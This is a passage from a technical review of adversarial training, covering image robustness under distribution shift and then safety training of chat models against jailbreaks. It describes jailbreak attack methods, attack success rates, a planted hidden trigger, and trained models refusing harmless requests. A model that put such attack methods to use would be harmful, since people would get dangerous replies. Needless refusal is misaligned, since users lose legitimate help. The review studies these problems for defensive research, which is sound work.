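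More recent models show that the type of data and the size of the network matter as well as the number of images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered images in six ways, including corruptions, renditions and overlaid geometric patterns, and counted how often a correct prediction became wrong. If n is the number of training images, the trend was

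$$\text{failure rate}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}n$$

in percentage points. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest would therefore reduce failures from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in the size of the network went with a reduction of 13.4 points, against 3.2 for a tenfold increase in data. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so neither figure isolates a cause.

The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the images. It was trained without labels on a carefully selected collection of images. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as much data, taken from the web, did almost as well.

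Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns. This made the networks robust to patterns with a different structure, but not to the same kind of pattern in new colours.

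## Misleading cues and new domains

Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy when objects appear against new backgrounds and from new angles, as in ObjectNet. One likely reason is that worst-case changes to the input weaken any cue that a small change can weaken, whether true or spurious, and training then moves the model towards the cues that remain.

Adversarial training can fail badly under distribution shift when it relies on a misleading cue. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, it keeps the one strong feature and drops the many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is a background that agrees with the label only half the time in the target distribution. The adversarially trained classifier then falls to 50% accuracy, while a classifier that averages the weak features stays at 99.997%.

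### Why splitting the weight helps against an attack

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this effect in linear regression. The output y depends only on the true cues, and the spurious cues correlate with them. If the model predicts θ · x and the adversary's limit is ε, the largest squared error on one example is

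$$\max_{\delta}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\big)^2$$

The size of the weights, ‖θ‖\_\*, depends on the adversary's limit. For a limit on the sum of the changes (the ℓ1 norm), it is the largest single weight. For a Euclidean limit (ℓ2), it is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for a limit on the largest single change (ℓ∞), it is the sum of their absolute values. For Gaussian data with an ordinary mean squared error of σ², the average is

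$$\Big(1-\frac2\pi\Big)\sigma^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\sigma+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2$$

For example, suppose y equals the true cue, which has variance 1, and the spurious cue is the true cue plus noise with standard deviation 0.2. One model puts a weight of 1 on the true cue, and another puts 0.5 on each cue. Without an adversary, the first model's error is 0 and the second's is 0.01. The table gives their errors for ε = 0.5.

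| Adversary's limit | True cue only | Half on each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes (ℓ1) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Largest change, spurious cue three times as large | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Under the first two limits, splitting the weight forces the adversary to spread its budget over two features. Under the third, it can change both features by the full ε, so splitting the weight doesn't help. In the last row, the spurious cue has three times the scale, so the model needs only a third of the weight for the same effect, and a change of ε does less damage.

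If the spurious cue is then no longer related to y but keeps the same variance, the error of the model that uses both cues rises from 0.01 to 0.51. The other model's error stays at zero.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern by minimising the formula numerically, with two true cues and three spurious ones. Under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, reliance on the spurious cues grew with ε. Under the ℓ∞ limit, it grew only when those cues had a larger scale than the true ones. These differences between norms come from the calculations, since the theorem gives only the formula and shows that some weight on spurious cues may be optimal. When they broke the correlation, performance always fell more for a model trained on all the features than for one restricted to the true cues, even when the first model had done better before the shift.

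### Tests with swapped backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues then compared ordinary ImageNet networks with 20 adversarially trained ones. These 20 were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, half trained with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean size and half with a limit on the change to each pixel, using five radii for each type of limit.

One test used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto another background. The new background comes from the same class in one version and a random class in the other, so the difference in accuracy shows how much a network relies on the background. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while one trained on worst-case inputs within a Euclidean radius of 5 lost 18.9%.

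The second test used Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds have their usual background. The researchers froze each network and trained only a new final layer. They then measured how much accuracy dropped on birds with the wrong background.

| Networks with a larger drop than ordinary training | Euclidean limit | Limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

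The evidence is strong for the Euclidean limit. For the per-pixel limit, about half the networks had a larger drop, as one would expect if training had no consistent effect. This fits the linear analysis, in which the result for the per-pixel limit depends on the scale of the spurious cue.

A third test added noise either to the object or to its surroundings. Euclidean adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the object, relative to the surroundings, on both datasets. Training with a per-pixel limit had the same effect on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on a dataset with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, a smaller change can make one class's background resemble another's, so the spurious cues are effectively weaker.

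Their comparison of ObjectNet with ImageNet-C is less convincing. Adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy as ordinary networks on corrupted images, but a smaller share than ordinary networks on ObjectNet, where the usual backgrounds are missing. However, less accurate models may keep a smaller share of their accuracy under a natural shift regardless of how they were trained. On the illustrative curve used earlier for effective robustness, a model with 76% standard accuracy keeps 83% of it, and one with 62% keeps 77%. ObjectNet also changes the viewing angle, so backgrounds may explain only part of the loss.

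In a last experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained ordinary networks on them. The more consistently the tints followed this pattern, the more accurate the networks were under attack on test images with the same tints. Accuracy rose up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. High robust accuracy on the ordinary test set may therefore come partly from a spurious cue, which can only be detected with a test in which the cue no longer predicts the class.

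### When perturbations reduce reliance on a false cue

Wang, Pan and Wang found that the outcome also depends on how easily each cue separates the classes and how often the spurious cue agrees with the label. In their model, each cue has a normal distribution around one of two opposite means. Its separability, m, is the square of the distance from zero to either mean, measured in standard deviations. The true cue always points to the label. The spurious cue points to the label in the majority group and to the opposite label in the minority group.

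If a linear classifier gives the spurious cue a relative weight of τ, its accuracy on unaltered data is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right)$$

with a plus sign for the majority and a minus sign for the minority. Here m₁ is the separability of the true cue, m₂ that of the spurious cue, and Φ the standard normal distribution function.

With m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4 and τ = 0.5, the denominator is √2, and the numerator is 3 for the majority and −1 for the minority. The accuracy is Φ(2.12), or 98%, for the majority and Φ(−0.71), or 24%, for the minority. The table adds two smaller weights.

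| Relative weight on the spurious cue | Majority | Minority | Source, 96% majority | Target, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 24% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 72% | 91% | 82% |
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

A weight of 0.5 is about the best choice when the majority makes up 96% of the training data, and 0.1 is about the best when it makes up 73%. Choosing the weight by clean test error on the source would lead to 0.5, which performs worst of the three weights on the target.

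To study the effect of perturbations, Wang, Pan and Wang replaced adversarial training with a simpler procedure in two stages:

1. Train a classifier on clean data.
2. Use its gradients to alter every training example once, then train a second classifier on the altered data.

They compared the two classifiers on clean data with equal groups. Both Euclidean and per-feature (ℓ∞) perturbations could lower accuracy when the spurious cue was easier to separate than the true cue and nearly always agreed with the label. Per-feature perturbations could raise accuracy when the spurious cue was moderately correlated with the label, or when the correlation was strong but the true cue was easier to separate.

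A least-squares classifier shows why, because it weights each cue in proportion to the average of the cue times the label, divided by the cue's variance within a class. With separabilities of 1 and 4, this average is 1 for the true cue and 2(2ζ − 1) for the spurious cue, where ζ is the majority's share of the data. A per-feature perturbation of 0.1 lowers both averages by 0.1 and does not change the variances.

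The true cue therefore loses 10% of its average. If ζ = 96%, the spurious cue's average falls from 1.84 to 1.74, a loss of 5%, so its relative weight rises. If ζ = 60%, its average falls from 0.4 to 0.3, a loss of 25%, so its relative weight drops. At ζ = 75%, the spurious cue also loses 10%, so its relative weight stays the same.

A Euclidean perturbation changes each cue in proportion to its weight, so the fraction of a cue that it removes is inversely proportional to the cue's variance. The spurious cue sometimes indicates the wrong class, so it varies more within a class and always loses the smaller fraction. The classifier therefore comes to rely on it more.

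In the two-stage procedure, the attack doesn't adapt as the model changes. Wang, Pan and Wang checked whether this mattered by running adversarial training with a new perturbation at every step, and found a similar pattern. But all their experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. They acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images, so a user can't calculate the direction of the effect in advance. Their printed formula for accuracy on perturbed data also contains an error, since it doesn't reduce to the formula above when the perturbation is zero.

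### One perturbation for a whole domain

If the training data come from several domains, the adversary can work on a whole domain at once. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), which adds the same alteration to every image in a domain:

$$\min_\theta\sum_e \max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta_e,y)\big]$$

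Here D_e is the distribution of domain e. Training stores one perturbation per domain. For each batch from a domain, it moves that domain's perturbation one step up the gradient of the batch's average loss and projects it back within the radius. It then adds the perturbation to every image in the batch and updates the model.

For a small radius, ordinary adversarial training adds ε times the average length of the gradients to the loss. DAT adds ε times the length of the average gradient, which is smaller when the gradients point in different directions. Suppose two images have gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first number is for the background and the second is for the object. Each gradient has length 1.41, but their average, (1, 0), has length 1.

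The ordinary penalty would fall from 1.41 to 1 if the model stopped using either the object or the background. The DAT penalty would stay at 1 if the model stopped using the object, but would fall to zero if it stopped using the background. DAT therefore discourages the model from using cues that affect the loss in the same way across a domain. The background is such a cue because much of the grass looks alike, while the cats on it differ in shape and position.

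The argument works best when one class dominates the domain. If most of the animals on grass are cows, making every picture less grassy raises the average loss of a model that uses grass to recognise cows. With equal numbers of cows and camels, the same small change would raise the loss on cows and lower it on camels, and the two effects would largely cancel. A shared perturbation may also damage a true cue if that cue looks the same in every image.

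Xin and colleagues tested the idea directly with the two sets of swapped backgrounds described above. They trained on images with backgrounds from the same class and tested on images with random backgrounds. Accuracy was 71.9% with ordinary training and 72.6% with DAT. With 4,185 test images, the 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Mixed and low-rank perturbations

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose two related methods that also restrict the form of the perturbation. They started from an experiment on NICO, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. As the perturbation radius grew, accuracy fell severely when each image had its own perturbation, but held up better when all images in a domain shared one. They suggest that simple patterns can represent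 backgrounds such as grass and snow because these consist of repeated parts.

Their first method, MAT, keeps several perturbations for each domain, usually 5 to 20, and adds a weighted average of them to every image:

$$\delta_e=\sum_{i=1}^k\alpha_i\delta_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

The adversary adjusts both the perturbations and the weights α. But an average of perturbations within the radius is also within the radius, so MAT cannot produce any alteration that DAT could not, and any advantage over DAT must come from a better search.

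The second method, LDAT, does narrow the choice. It builds the perturbation for each colour by multiplying a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one:

$$\delta_e=A_eB_e$$

For an image 224 pixels wide and a rank of 10, the two matrices contain 4,480 numbers instead of the 50,176 in a full perturbation. Their product can represent stripes, grids and broad gradients, but not the detailed outline of an object.

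Wang, Wang and colleagues also theoretically analyse a linear classifier with one true and one spurious cue. With ordinary training, a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the spurious cue rises with the strength of the false correlation. With a shared perturbation, under certain conditions, this bound need not rise. But the actual reliance could be well above the bound, so the theorem does not prove that it is small.

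### Results on several domains

These methods produce their most striking gains on Colored MNIST. The task has two classes, and the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. The digit's colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another. In the third domain the relationship reverses, so a model that relies on colour is right only 10% of the time.

Xin and colleagues compared DAT with other kinds of worst-case training. All figures are accuracies on unseen domains.

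| Training | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| One perturbation for all the data | 58.7% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| Simulated domains (Volpi and colleagues) | 56.3% | 69.5% | 80.2% | 41.2% |
| Wasserstein penalty (Sinha and colleagues) | 57.9% | 68.2% | 80.4% | 26.1% |
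| DAT | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

DAT's only clear gain over ordinary training, 9.9 points on Colored MNIST, depends on choosing the settings with images from the target domain. With settings chosen on source images, DAT averaged 52.1% and ordinary training 52.0%. On the reversed domain they scored 10.2% and 10.0%, so both models relied almost entirely on colour. Even with settings chosen on target images, DAT scored only 47.5% on the reversed domain, worse than random guessing.

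On the other three datasets, DAT led by half a point or less. A larger comparison covered six datasets and used validation data from the source domains. In that comparison, DAT averaged 71.2%, ordinary training 70.9% and CORAL 71.8%.

The results for MAT and LDAT follow the same pattern. Wang, Wang and colleagues also chose their Colored MNIST settings using target-domain data, and report accuracies of 65.4% for MAT, 52.5% for LDAT and 28.1% for ordinary training. On the other four datasets, average accuracy was 73.9% for MAT, 73.3% for LDAT, 72.9% for ordinary training and 72.4% for per-image adversarial training.

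They attribute part of LDAT's benefit to low rank, because it did worse on Colored MNIST with a rank setting of 200 or more. But those images are only 28 pixels wide, so any setting above 28 allows every possible perturbation. Rank therefore can't explain why accuracy fell from 24.9% at a setting of 200 to 10.3% at 1,000.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, Zou and Liu (2023) reran MAT and LDAT with source validation, using one run for each test domain and 20 random settings. OfficeHome, one of their datasets, shows everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

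| Training | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.5% | 76.2% | 82.2% | 66.9% |
| MAT | 52.2% | 78.3% | 85.9% | 66.0% |
| LDAT | 51.5% | 76.9% | 83.8% | 66.6% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 52.5% | 56.0% | 66.7% | 45.3% |

The gain on Colored MNIST almost disappeared. MAT led by 3.7 points on PACS, but the baseline it was compared with was probably weak, since ordinary training reached 85.5% on PACS in the DomainBed results.

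In Zou and Liu's experiments, per-image adversarial training lowered accuracy by 15 to 22 points on the three photographic benchmarks, although it had matched ordinary training on PACS in the experiments by Xin and colleagues. The likely reason is that Zou and Liu allowed much larger perturbations. They let each pixel value change by up to 4/255, which can add up to a Euclidean length of about 6 over a whole image, while Xin and colleagues tried Euclidean radii of 0.01 to 0.1. Zou and Liu also chose their settings by robust accuracy, which favours models that give up clean accuracy.

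Per-image training can still help when the shift is mild and the images are simple. On digits rotated by angles not in the training set, it raised average accuracy from 97.6% to 98.4%.

Training on shared perturbations is not a reliable defence if attacks are also expected. On VLCS, MAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%, compared with 41.8% for per-image adversarial training.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

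Another approach leaves the images unaltered and lets the adversary choose which group of training examples counts. GroupDRO, the method from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the highest average loss among groups that the user has defined:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of their losses, so it can't exceed the worst group's loss. This bound holds however the group proportions change, a kind of shift that a Wasserstein ball with fixed labels leaves out. In the example with separabilities of 1 and 4, accuracy on the worst group is highest when the weight is zero, which gives 84% accuracy on both groups.

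Training on the worst group, however, discourages a misleading cue only if relying on that cue gives high error in at least one group. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so a model that uses only colour is right at least 80% of the time in each. A model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time, so if the groups are the training domains, minimising error on the worst group still favours colour. If the groups are instead the digits whose colour agrees with the label and those whose colour doesn't, the colour model gets every digit in the second group wrong, and the shape model has the lower error on its worst group.

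This may explain why GroupDRO does poorly on domain benchmarks. On Colored MNIST with source validation, it scored 52.1%, compared with 51.5% for ordinary training. In the comparison by Xin and colleagues, it scored 80.4% on PACS and 36.8% on Terra Incognita, below ordinary training on both.

GroupDRO is more promising for a user who can label the suspected cue and has some training examples in which it points to the wrong class, such as land birds over water. These examples are needed because a group with no training examples contributes nothing to the loss.

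### Telling the model where to look

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines per-image adversarial training with guidance about which parts of the image matter. The method, EGAT, uses heat maps of the regions that most increase the score of a class. It keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and penalises changes in the prediction or the heat map under attack. It also blends images of the same class and trains the heat map to resemble a greyscale copy of the image, which serves as a rough guide to where the object is.

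A ResNet-50 was trained on each of the four VLCS collections in turn and tested on the other three. EGAT beat ordinary training in 11 of the 12 combinations, and average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 65.9%. A simpler method, which penalises the size of the input gradient, averaged 63.6%. The comparisons with DRE and SGDrop are unreliable. For each method, several results are identical to two decimal places when the training and test collections are swapped, which suggests a copying error.

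The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the adversary, because Chen and colleagues removed the adversarial part only in tests on the collection that the network was trained on. On that collection, clean accuracy was higher without it in most cases.

Better guidance improved accuracy on shifted data. When people marked the important regions by hand, the accuracy of networks trained on Caltech101 rose from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale guide lowered accuracy on VOC2007 to 41.0%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training.

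## Language models

Adversarial training on images relies on making tiny changes to pixel values. Text has no equivalent small changes, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. But a language model converts each word or part of a word (a token) into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Most worst-case training for text therefore alters the embeddings, or the activations that later layers calculate from them, rather than the words.

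### Perturbing embeddings for better accuracy

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) was an early use of this idea, aimed at higher accuracy on ordinary test questions rather than at defence against attackers. For each batch, the method takes several gradient steps that change the embeddings to raise the loss, keeping the change within a Euclidean limit. Each step also yields a gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the weights once, so the model learns from the milder alterations as well as the harshest one.

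Training on worst-case inputs raised BERT-base's overall test score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. It also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a set of hard school science questions from 64.4% to 65.4%. On a test of common sense, the gain was 1.3 points on the development questions but only 0.1 on the test questions.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, but it raised RoBERTa's scores on several language tasks. The amount of training data may explain part of this difference. RoBERTa's score rose by 3.6 points on a grammar task with 8,500 training sentences, but by only 0.4 on an inference task with 393,000 examples. This fits the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when examples are scarce. However, scores on two other tasks with small training sets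 rose by less than a point.

Later work found similar benefits in models such as DeBERTa, as Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same or fell slightly in the 2026 experiments described below, which perturb embeddings to make chat models safer.

### A safe reply to any prompt

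Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, still produce harmful replies. Adversarial training here aims to keep replies safe however the prompt is changed, rather than to give nearby inputs the same label. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful reply, corresponds to robust error. The share of harmless requests that the model refuses is one counterpart of clean error.

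An earlier method, R2D2, searched for harmful prompts in actual text, which took 2,565 forward passes through the model for each one. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced this with ten gradient steps on the embeddings and cut the computation for the whole training run by a factor of at least 299. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), starts from a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a safe refusal s. The adversary looks for the change δ to the embeddings that makes h most likely, and training then minimises

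$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(s\mid x+\delta)\big]+\text{loss on ordinary conversations}$$

If the model gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.4 and the refusal 0.2, the first term is log 2, or 0.69. At 0.01 and 0.9 it is −4.5. Without the second term, a model could do very well by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the probabilities with those of the original model and aims for a fixed margin between the two replies, which keeps the model from moving too far. (The printed loss has a stray minus sign, which would push the margin away from its target.)

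The perturbations to embeddings are too small to turn one word into another. Xhonneux and colleagues used radii of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of equal length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is at least 14 times the radius. Zhu and colleagues call an adversary that perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one that edits text, but this holds only if the radius is large enough to reach other words.

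CAT made all the models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested more resistant to text attacks on average. The perturbations seem essential, since fine-tuning one model, Gemma, with CAPO but without perturbations did not make it more robust. Fu and Wang (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They prove an upper bound on error under attacks on the original inputs, which falls as the radius of the training perturbations in embedding space grows. However, the proof covers simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, and the error itself need not fall when the bound does.

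### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation δ to a model's internal activations instead of its input. If f turns a prompt x into activations and g turns those into a reply, the model computes g(f(x) + δ) instead of g(f(x + δ)). *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that this is appealing because a perturbed activation may trigger a failure for which nobody has an example prompt.

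In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested latent adversarial training as a defence against unknown shifts between development and use. They compared how well it and ordinary adversarial training balanced clean accuracy with accuracy under new kinds of attack. Latent training improved this balance 68% more than ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet, but only 1.1% more on a text classification task.

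They also found that training could make unforeseen failures worse. Most versions of the image model trained on small pixel changes became more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. In some configurations, both methods strengthened a hidden trigger that they had planted in a language model.

The adversary in those experiments only raised the loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead used an adversary that perturbed four layers at once to steer the model towards a specific harmful reply. On Llama3-8B, the most successful of six attacks worked 14.3% of the time after plain refusal training and 6.8% after training with embedding and latent perturbations. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 61.3% instead of 63.9%.

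### Covering the range of real prompts

A model can withstand every small perturbation of its training prompts and still fail on a simple rewording that is not in the training set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to two errors. Training may fail to find the worst perturbation near a given prompt, or its prompts may cover too little of what people write. They argue that earlier methods address only the first error, even though Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust learning needs many examples.

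Prompts that exploit gaps in coverage tend to work on many models, whereas a prompt optimised against one model often fails on others. More local search therefore can't make up for missing prompts. Hu and colleagues generate new prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt, but a diffusion model learns prompts and replies together, so it can also sample prompts that would plausibly lead to a given reply.

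Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), works as follows:

1. Take harmful replies from an existing safety dataset.
2. Sample 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour from the diffusion model.
3. Keep the 16 that most reliably cause the target model to give a harmful reply, which leaves 1,600 prompts in total.
4. Run continuous adversarial training on these prompts, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

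### The bound and its assumptions

Let q(x | h) be the true distribution of prompts that lead to the harmful reply h, and p(x | h) the diffusion model's version. Let ℓ(x, h) be the loss after the worst local perturbation. The population risk averages ℓ over true prompts, and the surrogate risk averages it over sampled ones. The theorem makes two assumptions:

$$|\ell(x,h)|\le M,\qquad \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid h),\,p(\cdot\mid h)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

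TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Here ε measures the error of the sampler and isn't a perturbation radius. The conclusion is

$$|R_{\text{population}}-R_{\text{surrogate}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

For a fixed reply, the two average losses differ by the sum of (q − p)ℓ over all prompts. That sum is at most M times the sum of |q − p|, which is 2M times the total variation distance. Averaging over replies gives the result.

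Suppose there are only two prompts. People use each prompt half the time, but the sampler produces them 70% and 30% of the time, so the distance is 0.2. If their losses are −1 and 1 respectively, the true average is 0 and the sampled average is −0.4. The difference is exactly 2 × 1 × 0.2. For a loss that is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, the same argument gives a tighter limit of ε, so the sampled success rate would be off by at most 20 percentage points here.

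The bound doesn't guarantee that the trained models are robust. Hu and colleagues don't measure ε, and they keep only the most harmful prompts, so the training distribution differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem also ignores the sampling error from using 1,600 prompts. Clipping the loss would satisfy the first assumption, but they removed the loss thresholds because this improved robustness. Without them the loss is unbounded, since the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Even if ε were small, the models could fail on rare prompts, which hardly affect an average but which an attacker can choose.

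### Robustness and helpfulness

Hu and colleagues tested two chat models on 100 harmful behaviours with five attacks. The baselines include MixAT, which combines embedding perturbations with text attacks, and Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the activations that accompany harmful replies. GCG is a gradient-guided text attack. Under "Any attack", a behaviour counts as a failure if any of the five attacks succeeds. XSTest measures exaggerated caution, and a higher score means fewer refusals.

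| Model and training | GCG | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Latent | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
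| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| CAT | 9% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| MixAT | 5% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

The results support the distinction between the two errors. Llama was still vulnerable to diffusion prompts after CAT alone. When it was trained only on diffusion prompts, another attack succeeded 88% of the time. Only the combination of both methods kept the success rates of all five attacks fairly low.

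However, DAT's biggest advantage is on an attack that uses the same kind of generator as its training. The harmful behaviours came from a different benchmark, so the model generalised to new requests, but perhaps not to prompts from a different source. On Llama, DAT and CAT differ by at most five points on each of the other four attacks. The evidence from Qwen is stronger, because DAT also reduced the success rates of two other attacks, from 14% to 0% and from 11% to 2%.

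The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Among Llama versions matched for helpfulness, diffusion prompts succeeded 22% of the time after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, 61% after training on the 16 least effective, and 54% after training on a single effective prompt. The 22% is lower than the 32% in the table, possibly because the matched models were more cautious, scoring around 40% on XSTest.

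The loss in helpfulness is large. DAT lowered the XSTest score by 19.6 points on Llama and 28.4 on Qwen. On Qwen, it also reduced accuracy on hard science questions from 61.9% to 58.4%. Circuit Breakers shows no such loss, but its training data include XSTest. The latent-trained Llama is a public version from the project by Sheshadri and colleagues, who found almost no refusals of harmless requests in their own test. The measured loss therefore depends heavily on which harmless requests a test contains.

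When Hu and colleagues varied the training settings, DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at the same level of compliance. DAT was about as robust as the earlier methods when its compliance was close to the original model's. This comparison resembles effective robustness for images because it distinguishes a better method from one that only makes the model more cautious.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If 1% of requests are attacks and the Qwen figures apply to all requests, a harmful reply must be at least 34 times as bad as a needless refusal for DAT to reduce total harm. This calculation overstates the number of needless refusals, because XSTest uses requests that look risky, unlike most everyday requests.

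### How benchmarks can hide refusals

MMLU scores in the table hardly changed, even where refusals increased sharply. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that such benchmarks usually omit the chat format, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, so a model that refuses most requests in a chat can still score well. They found that a model trained with R2D2 refused to tell a story, apparently because the request was phrased as a command, like the harmful training prompts. They recommend testing harmless requests in the same format and style as the harmful ones.

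Putting more weight on the hardest prompts can make the problem worse. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add distributionally robust optimisation to CAT, CAPO and MixAT. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss over a batch with

$$\tau\log\ \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\ell/\tau)\big]$$

plus a term for the size of the allowed shift. With losses of 0 and 2 and τ = 1, the second example gets 88% of the weight, and with τ = 10 it gets 55%. In its best-performing form, WARDEN recalculates τ for every batch.

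| Model and training | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 97.5% | 51.5% |
| with WARDEN, τ recalculated | 20.6% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 97.5% | 58.2% |
| with WARDEN, τ recalculated | 12.1% | 47.5% | 56.5% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 100.0% | 64.2% |
| with WARDEN, τ recalculated | 4.5% | 100.0% | 64.0% |
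| with WARDEN, τ learned gradually | 0.0% | 65.0% | 63.6% |

The fall was larger on Zephyr than on Llama, whose 65% Zhang and colleagues call the main exception to otherwise good results. MMLU scores dropped by less than two points in both cases. The harmless set has only 40 requests, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 39 answers to 19 is far too large to be chance.

WARDEN's adversary can only reweight existing examples, so it can't introduce kinds of prompt that are missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. Broader training data, like the data DAT generates, address unfamiliar prompts more directly.

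### Training agents against an opponent

Some language models now act as agents that negotiate or make decisions for a user. In *Loyal Agents* (September 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues trained such agents to keep a user's private information from the other party and to resist manipulation. Their "adversarial" training is reinforcement learning against a fixed language model that tries to infer private facts from the agent's replies. This method is related to worst-case training but differs from it because it doesn't search for the worst input.

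For Qwen3-4B, the leakage score fell from 57.7% to 19.0%, averaged over three training runs, while the score for advancing the user's task rose from 52.5% to 59.5%. Against an opponent it had not trained with, the agent kept 86.5% of the reduction in leakage. A version trained without the opponent's inferences leaked 22.6 points more, which suggests that the opponent contributed substantially to the reduction.

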